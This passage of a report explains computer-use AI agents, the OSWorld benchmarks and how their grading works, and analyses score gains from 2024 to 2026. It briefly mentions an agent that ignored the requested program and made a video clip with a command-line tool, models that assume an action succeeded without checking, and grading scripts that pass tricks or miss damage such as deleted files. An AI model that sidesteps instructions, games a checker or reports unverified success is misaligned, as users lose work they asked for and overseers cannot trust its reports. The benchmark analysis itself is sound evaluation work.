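# AI agents on graphical interface tasks: how fast they improved, and whether scaling explains the sudden gains

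## What do computer-use agents do, and what would it mean for scaling to explain their progress?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a computer's screen or interface and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. It works in the programs people already use, such as a browser, a spreadsheet or an image editor, and needs no special connection to them. It is built around a language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text. Anthropic released such a model in public beta in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. Researchers often test these agents on OSWorld, a benchmark whose fixed set of mostly short tasks is carried out on a Linux desktop and marked automatically. Between the spring of 2024 and 2026, the best agents improved from passing about one in eight of those tasks to more than four in five. Human testers had passed 72%.

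The usual explanation for gains in AI is scaling (bigger models, more data and more computation). Whether it explains the progress of computer-use agents depends on what the agents have to do and on which of several different things "scaling" refers to.

### One task, one step at a time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a typical OSWorld task in its review of the benchmark. A presentation is open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint, and the instruction reads "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The run below is an illustration with invented coordinates.

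The software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model writes that the slide panel is on the left and the last slides are out of view, so it should scroll first. It then writes a line of Python, `pyautogui.scroll(-10, 150, 600)`. The software runs that line on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset, and sends back a new screenshot showing the last two slides. The model writes `pyautogui.click(150, 700)` to select one of them, and over the next steps opens the Slide menu and picks Duplicate Slide. Then it does the same for the other.

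The panel now holds two more slides, in the order A, copy of A, B, copy of B, because the command places each copy directly after the current slide, as LibreOffice's help page explains. The user probably wants the pair repeated as a pair, so the agent drags the copy of A to just below B, a step that a hasty agent would skip. It then saves the file with Ctrl+S and declares the task done.

Real runs are messier. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents ready-made commands in addition to the mouse and keyboard. It prints an eight-step attempt at a longer wording of this task that specifies the order of the copies. The agent requested the slide count, then tried to duplicate the last slide and failed. It repeated both steps and failed again. Then it successfully duplicated the second-to-last slide and retried the command that had failed twice. Jia and colleagues attribute the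 two failures to a wrong target position. The same command worked on the third try, after the presentation had gained a slide, but the list of actions doesn't show whether the agent had worked this out or simply kept trying.

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, formalizes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process with five parts: the possible states of the computer (S), the observations (O), the actions (A), a transition function (T) and a reward function (R). At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and issues an action a_t. The transition function turns the current state and that action into a new state, s_{t+1}, which yields the next observation, o_{t+1}. At the end, the reward function gives a number from 0 to 1.

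The task is "partially observable" because a screenshot shows only part of the computer's state. It leaves out the slides further up the panel, the contents of the clipboard and much else. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares the model's view to a flipbook, because the model sees a series of still images and misses any notification that appears and vanishes between them.

The loop stops when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 actions. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with the screenshot, the reasoning and the action at every step.

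### The software around the model

The model operates the computer through a separate program, called a scaffold, which captures the screen, sends it to the model, executes the actions the model returns and keeps the history. Many engineers call this program a harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

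Some scaffolds send the model only a screenshot. Others add or substitute the accessibility tree, which operating systems produce to describe the elements on the screen in text for assistive software such as screen readers. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so Xie and colleagues filtered it down to a table of each element's type, name, text, position and size. Some scaffolds also divide the work between models. According to the *OSWorld* website, a common arrangement has a general model plan the next move and a specialised one find the place to click.

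Agents also differ in the actions they can take. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Computer use tool*, describes a model that can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The scaffold runs them in order and stops if one fails. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Computer use*, adds an option for the model to write short scripts and combine them with visual control as needed. Such an agent may finish a "desktop task" with very little clicking.

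The scaffold also determines what the agent remembers. Under a standard prompt reprinted in *DSAgentBench* (2026), the agent must write complete code at every step and must not reuse variables or functions from earlier steps. Anything it needs to remember has to be in the history the scaffold sends, which in the original OSWorld tests consisted of the three most recent observations and actions.

### Why good programmers made poor clerks

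The slide task draws on four skills. Grounding means finding the right place on the screen to carry out an intention such as "select slide A". Knowledge of the program includes knowing where Duplicate Slide puts the copy. Planning means putting the steps in a workable order, and noticing errors means comparing the new screenshot with what the last action should have produced.

By 2024 language models could already write useful code, which takes planning and extensive knowledge, so the obvious gap was grounding. Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often alongside code comments that gave a detailed and correct plan. The misclicks may not have caused the failures, and the sample covers only one family of models. Still, the finding is consistent with Anthropic's report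 that, when it trained its own system, teaching the model to count pixels accurately was critical to giving mouse commands.

Poor vision was part of the problem. Most vision models of the time had been trained on images with far lower resolution than an ordinary monitor, and in the OSWorld tests, agents given only screenshots did better when the screenshots had higher resolution.

Mistakes are also easier to notice in code than on a desktop. A misspelt function name stops the program, and the error message often points to the line. A click in the wrong place can open another menu or select the wrong slide without producing an error. In one scaffold, whose instructions are printed in *OpenGCUA* (2026), positions run from 0 to 1,000 on each axis, but the software reads a pair of values no greater than 1 as fractions of the screen. An agent that aims for the top-left corner with `click(1, 1)`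 therefore hits the bottom-right one, and no error appears.

The scaffold can cause a click to miss even when the model locates its target correctly. Suppose the scaffold shrinks a screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to 960 to save computation, and the model correctly locates a button in the middle of the smaller image, at pixel 480. If the scaffold doesn't double that number, the click lands a quarter of the way across the real screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns developers that this kind of mismatch arises when the company's servers shrink an oversized image before the model receives it.

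The agent has no error messages to rely on, so it has to check its own work, and models do this unevenly. Anthropic warns that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, and suggests a prompt that requires a check after every step. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model compare screenshots from before and after an action, with a red circle marking the click and an enlarged view of the area around it.

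Xie and colleagues also blame much of the agents' weakness on their models' training data, because the internet holds enormous amounts of code but very few step-by-step records of people using software. Asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in GIMP, an image editor, one agent failed to find the right menu and opened menus at random until it ran out of steps. Agents struggled to erase the highlighting in a document, which any office worker can do. But they easily monitored the processor for 30 seconds and printed the results, a job many people would find hard, because it takes only a few typed commands.

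People don't normally record such steps, so someone has to produce the records before they can be used for training. *ComputerSD* (2026) gives a sample in which an agent turning on auto-save in Impress clicks the Tools menu at (251, 68), then Options at (268, 467).

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computation spent on it. In a common form it reads:

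L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the computation used in training. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the size of the removable part, and α (alpha) sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows.

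Returns to computation diminish steeply. If α is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the computation cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and halving that part takes roughly a million times the computation. The formula is valuable because the loss follows it regularly, so developers can fit it to small training runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it.

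A model's loss does not predict whether an agent will succeed at a task such as duplicating two slides. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and the position of a slide thumbnail contributes very little to it. Researchers also measure loss by always giving the model the true preceding text, whereas an agent has to work from the results of its own earlier actions, so a bad click at step three changes the screen it faces at step four. The agent's score depends on the final state of the file, which may be correct despite several mistakes or wrong because of a single one.

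Predicting task success from computation therefore requires a second curve, relating loss to success rate, which the power law does not provide. Researchers have to estimate this curve from the results of actual agents. It may bend sharply, which is why the debate over "emergent" abilities (absent in smaller models, present in larger ones) is relevant here. The curve can also shift, because post-training, the stage after general pre-training that gives a model particular skills, can make one model a far better agent than another with the same pre-training loss.

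### Four things people call scaling

Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. A larger model can store more about menus and file formats, and may perceive a screen better. It also takes more computation at every step.

Data can mean the general text and images used in pre-training or, for agents, demonstrations of people using computers. *OpenCUA* (2025) collected such demonstrations across three operating systems and more than 200 applications and websites, and reported that its agents kept improving as the data grew. Both kinds count as "more data", but there is no reason to expect the same curve from adding a thousand demonstrations as from adding a trillion words. Model size and the amount of general data largely determine training compute, the C in the formula, since a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations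 per parameter per token.

Reinforcement learning uses compute to have a model attempt tasks repeatedly. A checker grades the outcomes, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind the company's first agent as a combination of an existing model's vision with reasoning trained in this way. More of this compute can raise success without adding parameters. But the training needs tasks that a program can grade reliably, and somebody has to build them, so a gain credited to compute may be due as much to the new tasks.

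Inference compute is the computation an agent uses while it works on a task. It increases when the agent reasons for longer, takes more steps or makes several attempts, but the model's parameters don't change. OpenAI reported "test-time scaling" for its agent, meaning that the success rate rose when the agent could take more steps. The difference between two scores obtained with different step limits therefore partly reflects the limits.

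These four inputs usually grow together from one model release to the next, alongside changes to the scaffold and the training recipe. So the fact that newer models are bigger and score higher is weak evidence that any one input caused the gains. To show that scaling explains them, researchers would need to vary one input while holding the others fixed, fit a curve to the results at smaller values, and show that it closely predicts the results at larger ones.

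### Jumps, and a fairer ruler for them

In this report, a sudden gain, or jump, is a rise in score well above what the earlier trend of the same series, measured in the same way, would give. If agents gain five percentage points a quarter for a year and then gain 20 in the next quarter, that may be a jump. If the tasks were revised at the same time, or the step budget rose from 15 to 100, the new score belongs to a different series and can't be compared with the earlier trend.

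Percentages are misleading near the ends of the scale, because an agent at 95% cannot gain ten points however much it improves. Log-odds correct for this. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. A success rate of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 73% (2.7 successes per failure) gives about 1, and 88% (7.3 successes per failure) gives about 2.

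A benchmark's best score might rise from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in successive half-years. In percentage points, the gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down. In log-odds, the scores are about −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which form a straight line. Log-odds can also mislead near 0% and 100%, where a few tasks change them a lot. A move from 98% to 99% adds 0.7 to the log-odds, but on the 361 tasks that most OSWorld evaluations use, it amounts to three or four tasks.

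A real jump in the agents' scores would also show up on this scale when the tasks, scaffold and step budget are held constant. Whether the rise was sudden or gradual, explaining it requires working out how much came from model size, data, reinforcement learning or longer runs, and how much came from something else, such as the scaffold or the tests themselves.

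## How is skill at operating a computer tested?

If a test of the slide task records only whether the copies appeared, a failure doesn't show whether the agent clicked in the wrong place, didn't know the program, planned badly or overlooked a mistake. Researchers have therefore built some tests around a single click, to measure one skill separately, and others around a whole machine, to come closer to the work people want done.

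### Pointing at a still picture

ScreenSpot tests only grounding. Each item pairs a screenshot from a phone, a computer or a web page with a short instruction, such as "close this window". The model answers with a position, which counts as correct if it falls inside a box marking the target. Each item ends after that one answer, so the model doesn't have to plan or keep track of a series of steps.

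ScreenSpot-Pro uses the same method on professional software and high-resolution screens, where the targets are much smaller relative to the image. An icon 24 pixels square covers about 0.03% of a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and 0.007% of a screen with twice the width and height. If the scaffold shrinks the larger screen's image to 1,280 pixels wide, the model receives an icon only 8 pixels across.

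These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they can mark a valid click as wrong. Many programs let the user tick a checkbox by clicking its label, and a test would reject that click if its target box were drawn around the checkbox alone. The larger limitation is that the instruction already names the thing to click, so a model could do very well without knowing which menu in Impress contains Duplicate Slide.

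### Tasks in a browser

The early browser tests resembled exercises more than real work. MiniWoB++ (2018) consists of small artificial web pages where the agent might have to press a named button or fill in a form. Xie and colleagues, who compared earlier benchmarks with their own, count 125 tasks in it, each with its own checking function. They also point out that its action set, like those of some later browser tests, omits common actions such as right-clicking or holding Ctrl to select several items.

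Mind2Web (2023) moved to real websites, but only as recordings. In each of its 2,350 tasks, the agent has to predict the next action in a recorded demonstration, and it can't go anywhere the demonstrator didn't go. If the demonstrator found a cheap flight by sorting the results by price and the agent chooses to set a maximum price instead, the test counts that valid choice as an error. Xie and colleagues criticize this whole family of benchmarks for assuming that each task has a single solution.

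WebArena (2023) lets the agent act on working websites of familiar kinds. The sites run on the researchers' own servers, so the agent can take any route it likes and the researchers can restore the sites afterwards. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with different details filled in each time. An agent that can't handle one template is likely to fail most of the tasks made from it, so the 812 tasks carry less information than 812 unrelated ones would. Human testers given a sample of 100 tasks by Xie and colleagues got 88% right and took a median of 35 seconds per task.

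Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. Pages there change too often for fixed scripts to grade the attempts, so a language model judges the record of each one. Agents face cookie banners, redesigns and checks that block automated visitors, as they would when working for a real user. But a site may be harder to use in June than it was in March, so the scores of agents tested in those months may not be fully comparable. Self-hosted copies of websites avoid this problem by leaving out those obstacles.

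### Whole devices

Testing whether an agent can take a figure from an email, put it in a spreadsheet and save the file in the right folder requires a whole operating system, not just a browser. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) names OSWorld and AndroidWorld as the first benchmarks to place agents inside a real computer or phone system. AndroidWorld runs its tasks on an emulated Android phone and checks the state of the phone afterwards. Windows Agent Arena adapts OSWorld's framework to Windows, which most office workers use. *Agent S* (2024) tested an agent on all 154 Windows Agent Arena tasks.

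OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, because its programs are free to copy and easy to inspect. One application is enough for 268 of the tasks, and the other 101 need several. Nine computer science students, all among the paper's authors, spent about 1,800 hours over three months writing the tasks, or roughly five hours each. They took ideas from help forums, video tutorials and official manuals, and adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks.

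Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they come from users' requests for features that the program has dropped or never had. One asks for Chrome's menus in Korean, which the Linux version of Chrome doesn't offer in its settings. An agent passes these tasks by declaring them impossible, and would fail if it found a workaround. An agent that immediately declared every task impossible would therefore pass 8% of the benchmark.

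An analysis cited by Epoch AI found that the median task requires a minimum of six actions, counting clicks, text entries and key commands. About 12% of tasks need more than 20. One of the longest, marking a class's multiple-choice English exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

### One OSWorld task from start to finish

The OSWorld documentation includes the complete file for one task, in which the agent must save a web page as a PDF. The file contains the instruction, the commands that set up the machine, and the name of the function that checks the result.

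The software first restores the virtual machine to a saved state. It then starts Chrome, with an open port that lets the checker inspect the browser from outside, and loads a blog post about AI agents. Many OSWorld tasks begin like this, in the middle of someone's work, because that is when people tend to ask for help.

The agent now receives the instruction to save the open page to the desktop as a PDF, with the default filename and the margins set to none. The file doesn't prescribe a route, but a sensible one starts with the agent writing `pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 'p')`, which opens the print window. The agent selects "Save as PDF", opens the additional settings and changes the margins. Then it clicks Save, picks the desktop in the window that appears, keeps the suggested name and confirms. Once a new screenshot shows that the window has closed, it returns `DONE`.

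Some tasks need an extra step before the result is checked. The documentation for the UK Government's implementation of OSWorld divides a run into "config", which prepares the machine, "post-config", which produces whatever the checker needs, and "evaluate", which runs the check. For a spreadsheet, post-config may press Ctrl+S, so an agent that made the right changes but didn't save them can still pass.

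Functions called getters collect the evidence for checking the PDF. Here, one getter fetches the file with the expected name from the desktop, and another makes a fresh PDF from the same web address to serve as the reference. A function called a metric, in this task `compare_pdfs`, then compares the two. Making the reference at the time of the test allows for edits to the blog post, although a change between the agent's save and the check could still cause a mismatch.

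A metric that compares only the text of a file would miss wrong margins, while one that compares every pixel might reject a correct file because an image on the page had changed. OSWorld required choices like this for one program after another, and ended up with 134 checking functions. The software reads the browser's stored cookies to check whether an agent has deleted Amazon's, and it reads the accessibility tree of the message window to check an email that the agent has drafted but not sent.

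### The human baseline

Agents are now measured against a human success rate of 72.36%. To get this figure, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students with basic computer skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. The students took a median of 112 seconds per task, though a considerable number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects that much of the extra time was spent learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP.

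The students passed 267 of the 369 tasks, or 72%. If these tasks are a sample of the many that somebody could have written, chance alone gives that rate a margin of error of four to five percentage points either way. The students passed 81% of the presentation tasks but only 47% of the tasks in Thunderbird, an email program, though there were just 15 Thunderbird tasks.

The paper doesn't analyse why people failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, limited motivation and faulty tasks. The 72% is what bright newcomers scored on the 2024 version, and if Epoch AI is right, it is neither a ceiling nor the level of a practised office worker. Xie and colleagues reissued the benchmark as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, changed most of the instructions. An agent's score of 75% on the current tasks is therefore not directly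 comparable with the students' 72%.

### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 the group behind OSWorld released *OSWorld 2.0*, a separate benchmark of 108 much longer tasks. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times the median for the original tasks. That ratio probably understates the difference, because the original times came from students who were still learning the programs.

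In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. The company's guidelines, open on the screen, give the account codes and attachment rules. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are on a bank's website, and some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can settle, so a careful agent would ask before submitting.

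The designers built and host 31 websites for such tasks, including an email service, a bank, a team chat and several business portals. As with WebArena, self-hosting protects the tasks from redesigns and blocks on automated visitors. It also lets the designers set each site's contents at the start and read them at the end. They keep names, dates and amounts consistent across the sites, because an accidental contradiction could send an agent looking for a problem that wasn't part of the task.

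Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers the agent's questions using only a fixed set of facts about the task, so a run can include a conversation without a person. The software can also insert an email or chat message while the agent is working, which the agent will miss if it only checks its inbox at the start.

Few tasks test these features, although they are prominent in the design. The paper labels only ten tasks as involving a situation that changes and only six as testing whether the agent asks the user for help. Many more require the agent to combine evidence from several sources (46) or work out something unstated (43). The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent handles interruptions.

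For work of this length, a single pass-or-fail result loses a lot of information. OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and checks them all in the machine's final state, so the order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. This gives a partial score alongside the stricter success rate. Code checks most of the points. Where code can't, such as when an email has to suit its occasion, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. Model judging accounts for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of any one task.

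The designers also checked the tasks and their scoring rules. A coding agent wrote trial cases for each rule, two people completed each task, and several leading AI agents then attempted it. The agents' attempts served to expose solutions that the task's author hadn't thought of, including legitimate ones that would fail under the rules and tricks that would pass.

### The errors that each kind of grading invites

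| Benchmark | Environment | Typical length | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-Pro | Still screenshots | One click | Position inside a marked box |
| MiniWoB++ | Small artificial web pages | A few actions | Script for each task |
| Mind2Web | Recordings of real websites | One step at a time | Match with the recorded action |
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | About 35 seconds for a person | Answer matching and state checks |
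| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | Several steps | Model as judge |
| AndroidWorld | Emulated phone | Several steps | Check of the final state |
| Windows Agent Arena | Windows virtual machine | Several steps | Script that checks the final state |
| OSWorld | Ubuntu virtual machine | About 2 minutes for a person | Script that checks the final state |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop with 31 self-hosted websites | About 1.6 hours for a person | Checkpoints in the final state, some judged by a model |

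Answer matching works for questions with a short reply, such as the price of a product. A strict comparison may reject "$1,200" because the stored answer is "1200", while a loose one may accept a reply that contains the right figure among several wrong ones. OSWorld's library has functions for both strict and loose comparison. Stored answers also go out of date, so when a task asks for a paper's citation count, OSWorld looks up the correct number at the time of grading.

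Scripts that inspect the final state allow any route, which is their great advantage over recorded demonstrations. But the programmer has to foresee every acceptable result and exclude every unacceptable one. Epoch AI found scripts that could reject correct results and others that could accept bad ones. One task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its script also requires pick-up and return at noon, which the instruction never mentions. In another, a user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from an oversized spreadsheet, and the script accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Task writers can list alternative results, but only the ones they think of, which is a particular problem for creative work. *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, treats grading as a central difficulty because there are often many good ways to make a slide.

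Such a script also doesn't check how the agent produced the result. In one OSWorld task, the user asks for a clip from a video and specifies GIMP, which is poorly suited to video. One agent instead made the clip by typing a command for ffmpeg, a video tool. Xie and colleagues list this among the tasks that are easier for agents than for people, while noting that the agent ignored part of the instruction. Most users would be happy with the clip, but it is no evidence that the agent can operate a graphical program.

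A checking script can miss damage for the same reason. If it only looks for a new PDF on the desktop, it will pass an agent that also deleted another file. Xie and colleagues acknowledge they found no efficient way to detect such side effects. OSWorld 2.0 adds separate safety checks to some of its tasks.

A model can judge things that are hard to express in code, such as whether an edited photograph looks right. But it can also accept wrong work that looks right, or be too lenient toward a style like its own. OSWorld 2.0 accepted a set of judging instructions only if several models could use it to tell correct results from deceptively similar wrong ones. Even so, the judge in its main tests was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. The 11.53% figure limits how much the judge can affect the partial score, but it doesn't limit the effect on the success rate in the same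 way. A task counts as complete only if everything is right, so one mistaken verdict can turn a pass into a fail.

Checkpoints separate an agent that nearly finished from one that did nothing, but they can reward the wrong thing. The OSWorld 2.0 paper gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, a driving route through the same places earns the credit. Someone also has to decide how much each checkpoint is worth. If the expense claim had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent met 25 of them, its partial score would be 93%, even though the accounts department might still send the claim back.

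## How fast did scores rise, and which rises were sudden?

In April 2024 the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested on OSWorld passed 12.24% of the tasks, or about 45 of the 369. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and used the accessibility tree instead of screenshots. Agents that used screenshots did worse. One that ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's next main model, passed about 5%.

### The record, 2024 to 2026

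Anthropic's first computer-use model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in October 2024. Anthropic reported that it passed 14.9% of the tasks using screenshots alone, nearly twice the score of the next-best screenshot-only agent, and 22.0% when it could take 50 steps instead of 15. Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding* quotes the company calling the feature slow and often error-prone.

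Three months later OpenAI announced 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent. This was 16 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October score, but each company had run its own tests, with different step budgets. When the benchmark's maintainers ran OpenAI's model in July 2025, it passed 26.0% of the tasks with 15 steps, 31.3% with 50 and 30.5% with 100. The 50-step score is only nine points above Claude's, and the tasks had been revised between the two tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no score on the revised version, so nobody can say how sudden the rise was.

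These runs appeared in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the announcement of the revised benchmark by XLANG Lab, which maintains it. To get a "verified" score, a developer normally gives the lab its agent's code, and the lab runs it. Institutions the lab trusts may submit their records instead.

Elaborate scaffolds led the first official results. CoACT-1, from Salesforce and two American universities, completed 60.8% of tasks. It combines several models and lets them write code. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 43.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, overtook CoACT-1 with an official score of 62.9%, using only screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions.

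The first official score above the human testers' 72.36% came in December 2025, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a web-agent company's copy of the maintainers' results. Agent S3, a scaffold using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, scored 72.6%, a lead of about one task. To do so, it made ten attempts at each task and picked the best one.

Single models passed the human testers' score in the spring of 2026, though the exact date depends on whose figures one accepts. GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) credits Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 72.5%, which would put it slightly above the human testers in February. It scored 72.1% in the official run, about one task below them. Future Humanism (2026), a technology blog, called OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the first general-purpose model to pass the human score, with 75% in March, but that was OpenAI's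 own figure. The first official single-model scores above the human testers' date from 20 April 2026, when Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 73.1% and Holo3, a specialised model from the French firm H Company, averaged 80.4% over two runs.

By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was the official leader among single models with 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4%. A scaffold called Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also write code, had reached 90.2%.

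Anthropic's recent models score within about two percentage points of each other. R&D World (2026) lists the companies' own scores as 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Fable 5 and 83.4% for Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. Two points is about seven tasks, so the differences between the Anthropic scores are weak evidence of which model is better at using a computer. Opus 5 passes 83.4% of OSWorld but gets 75.7% on a newer set of more than 300 tasks, which *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) marks subgoal by subgoal.

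Yutori's copy dates from 7 August, before the release of Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, developers had begun to move to OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks. OpenAI used it to present GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used it to present Fable 5.1, according to the software company Vellum. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), about the 17 November launch, covers tests of professional, legal and coding work but gives no score on either version of OSWorld. The comparable record for single models therefore ends at 86% for now.

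### Five Claude models under the same conditions

The scores above come from runs with different step budgets, scaffolds and evaluators, so they are a poor guide to which rises were sudden. In the official results, five Claude models form one reasonably clean series because they all had 100 steps, worked from screenshots and couldn't use code as a shortcut.

The rates below are based on models' release dates, not the leaderboard's dates, which show when each model was tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 came out three months apart, but the leaderboard lists both under 28 July 2025, which would make the improvement between them look instantaneous.

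| Model | Release | Score | Log-odds | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 35.6% | −0.59 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 41.4% | −0.35 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 62.9% | 0.53 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 72.1% | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 83.4% | 1.61 | 2.2 | 0.13 |

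The summer of 2025 stands out on both scales. The score rose 21.5 points between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, in a little over four months. If the log-odds had kept rising at the rate of the previous interval, Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 50%. It scored 12 points higher, which is about 45 extra tasks.

Chance may have affected these five scores, because each comes from a single run and an agent that attempts the same tasks twice rarely passes exactly the same ones. The leaderboard lists their standard deviations as 0.0 only because there were no repeat runs to compare. When Agent S3 ran the benchmark ten times with GPT-5, with one attempt per task in each run, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

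If the Claude scores vary by as much, a forecast extrapolated from two of them is less certain than either score, and its distance from a third score would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The actual distance was 12 points, more than two and a half times that. Scores also rose sharply in Anthropic's own tests, from 42.2% for Sonnet 4 to 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5. So the improvement was real, and bad luck in one official run can't explain most of it.

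It is less clear whether this was a jump, because the answer depends on the step budget. The maintainers also tested the first three models with 15 and 50 steps, so the same forecast can be made at three step budgets.

| Step budget | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Forecast for Sonnet 4.5 | Actual score of Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27.1% | 31.2% | 37.9% | 42.9% |
| 50 | 35.8% | 43.9% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
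| 100 | 35.6% | 41.4% | 50.5% | 62.9% |

At 50 steps, Sonnet 4.5 beat the trend by less than two points, well within the noise. It beat the trend by five points at 15 steps and by far more at 100 steps.

Some of the difference probably comes from Sonnet 4, which scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50. An agent left running can occasionally ruin good work, but this drop looks more like an unlucky run. If Sonnet 4 had matched its 50-step score of 43.9% at 100 steps, the forecast for its successor would have been about 57%, and the apparent jump would have been half as large.

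The rest came from Sonnet 4.5's second 50 steps, which added almost five points, while neither of the older models gained anything from theirs. Sonnet 4.5 could evidently still make progress late in an attempt, such as by recovering from a mistake, when the older models had already succeeded or got stuck. A test that stopped every agent at 50 steps would not have shown this improvement.

With all five results, the series also looks smoother than it did in September 2025. A straight line in log-odds, rising by 0.13 a month, passes within about four points of every score. Sonnet 4 falls three points below the line and Sonnet 4.5 four points above it. A line fitted to known scores always looks better than a forecast, and five results are very few. Still, the summer of 2025 looks more like a temporary rise to about twice the usual pace than a break from the earlier trend.

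The last interval needs more caution because Opus is a larger and more expensive tier of model than Sonnet. Some of the gain from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5 may reflect the change of tier rather than five months of progress. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, more than six weeks before Opus 5, yet Fable 5 has the higher score. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. If the series ends with Fable 5 instead, scores rise by 3.8 points a month in the final interval, or 0.24 in log-odds, which is faster than in the summer of 2025 on the log-odds scale. If the series includes only Sonnet models, it ends in February 2026 and one of its three intervals is fast.

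Sources also disagree about Sonnet 4.6's score. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, drawing on a comparison published by Google, reports 78.4%, six points more than the official run. Using that figure would raise the rate for the interval before Sonnet 4.6 from 0.09 to 0.16 in log-odds and lower the rate for the interval after it from 0.13 to 0.06. The official score is the right one for this series because the other four scores come from the same source. Still, the six-point difference is larger than the whole gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.

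### Did other developers speed up at the same time?

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also made faster gains in the second half of 2025, which makes it less likely that the cause was something only Anthropic did. The maintainers tested three of ByteDance's general models with 100 steps and no coding actions. Scores rose from 33.8% for the late April 2025 version to 40.0% for the mid-July version, or about 2.4 points a month. They then rose to 61.9% for Seed-1.8 in December, or 4.3 points a month. In log-odds, the monthly gain rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

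ByteDance's scores followed much the same pattern as Claude's, rising from the low 40s in the middle of 2025 to just above 60% by the end of the year. ByteDance's fast interval began and ended later than Anthropic's, and its scores also come from single runs. But two companies on different continents sped up within a few months of each other, Anthropic to more than twice its earlier pace and ByteDance to nearly twice, so an explanation that applies only to Claude can't account for both.

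Moonshot AI reached the same level a little later. Its Kimi-VL model scored 10.3% in July 2025 tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% at the end of January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% in April. The first gain was much faster than the second, but there is no Kimi score between July and January, so the gain can't be dated more closely.

### The web came first

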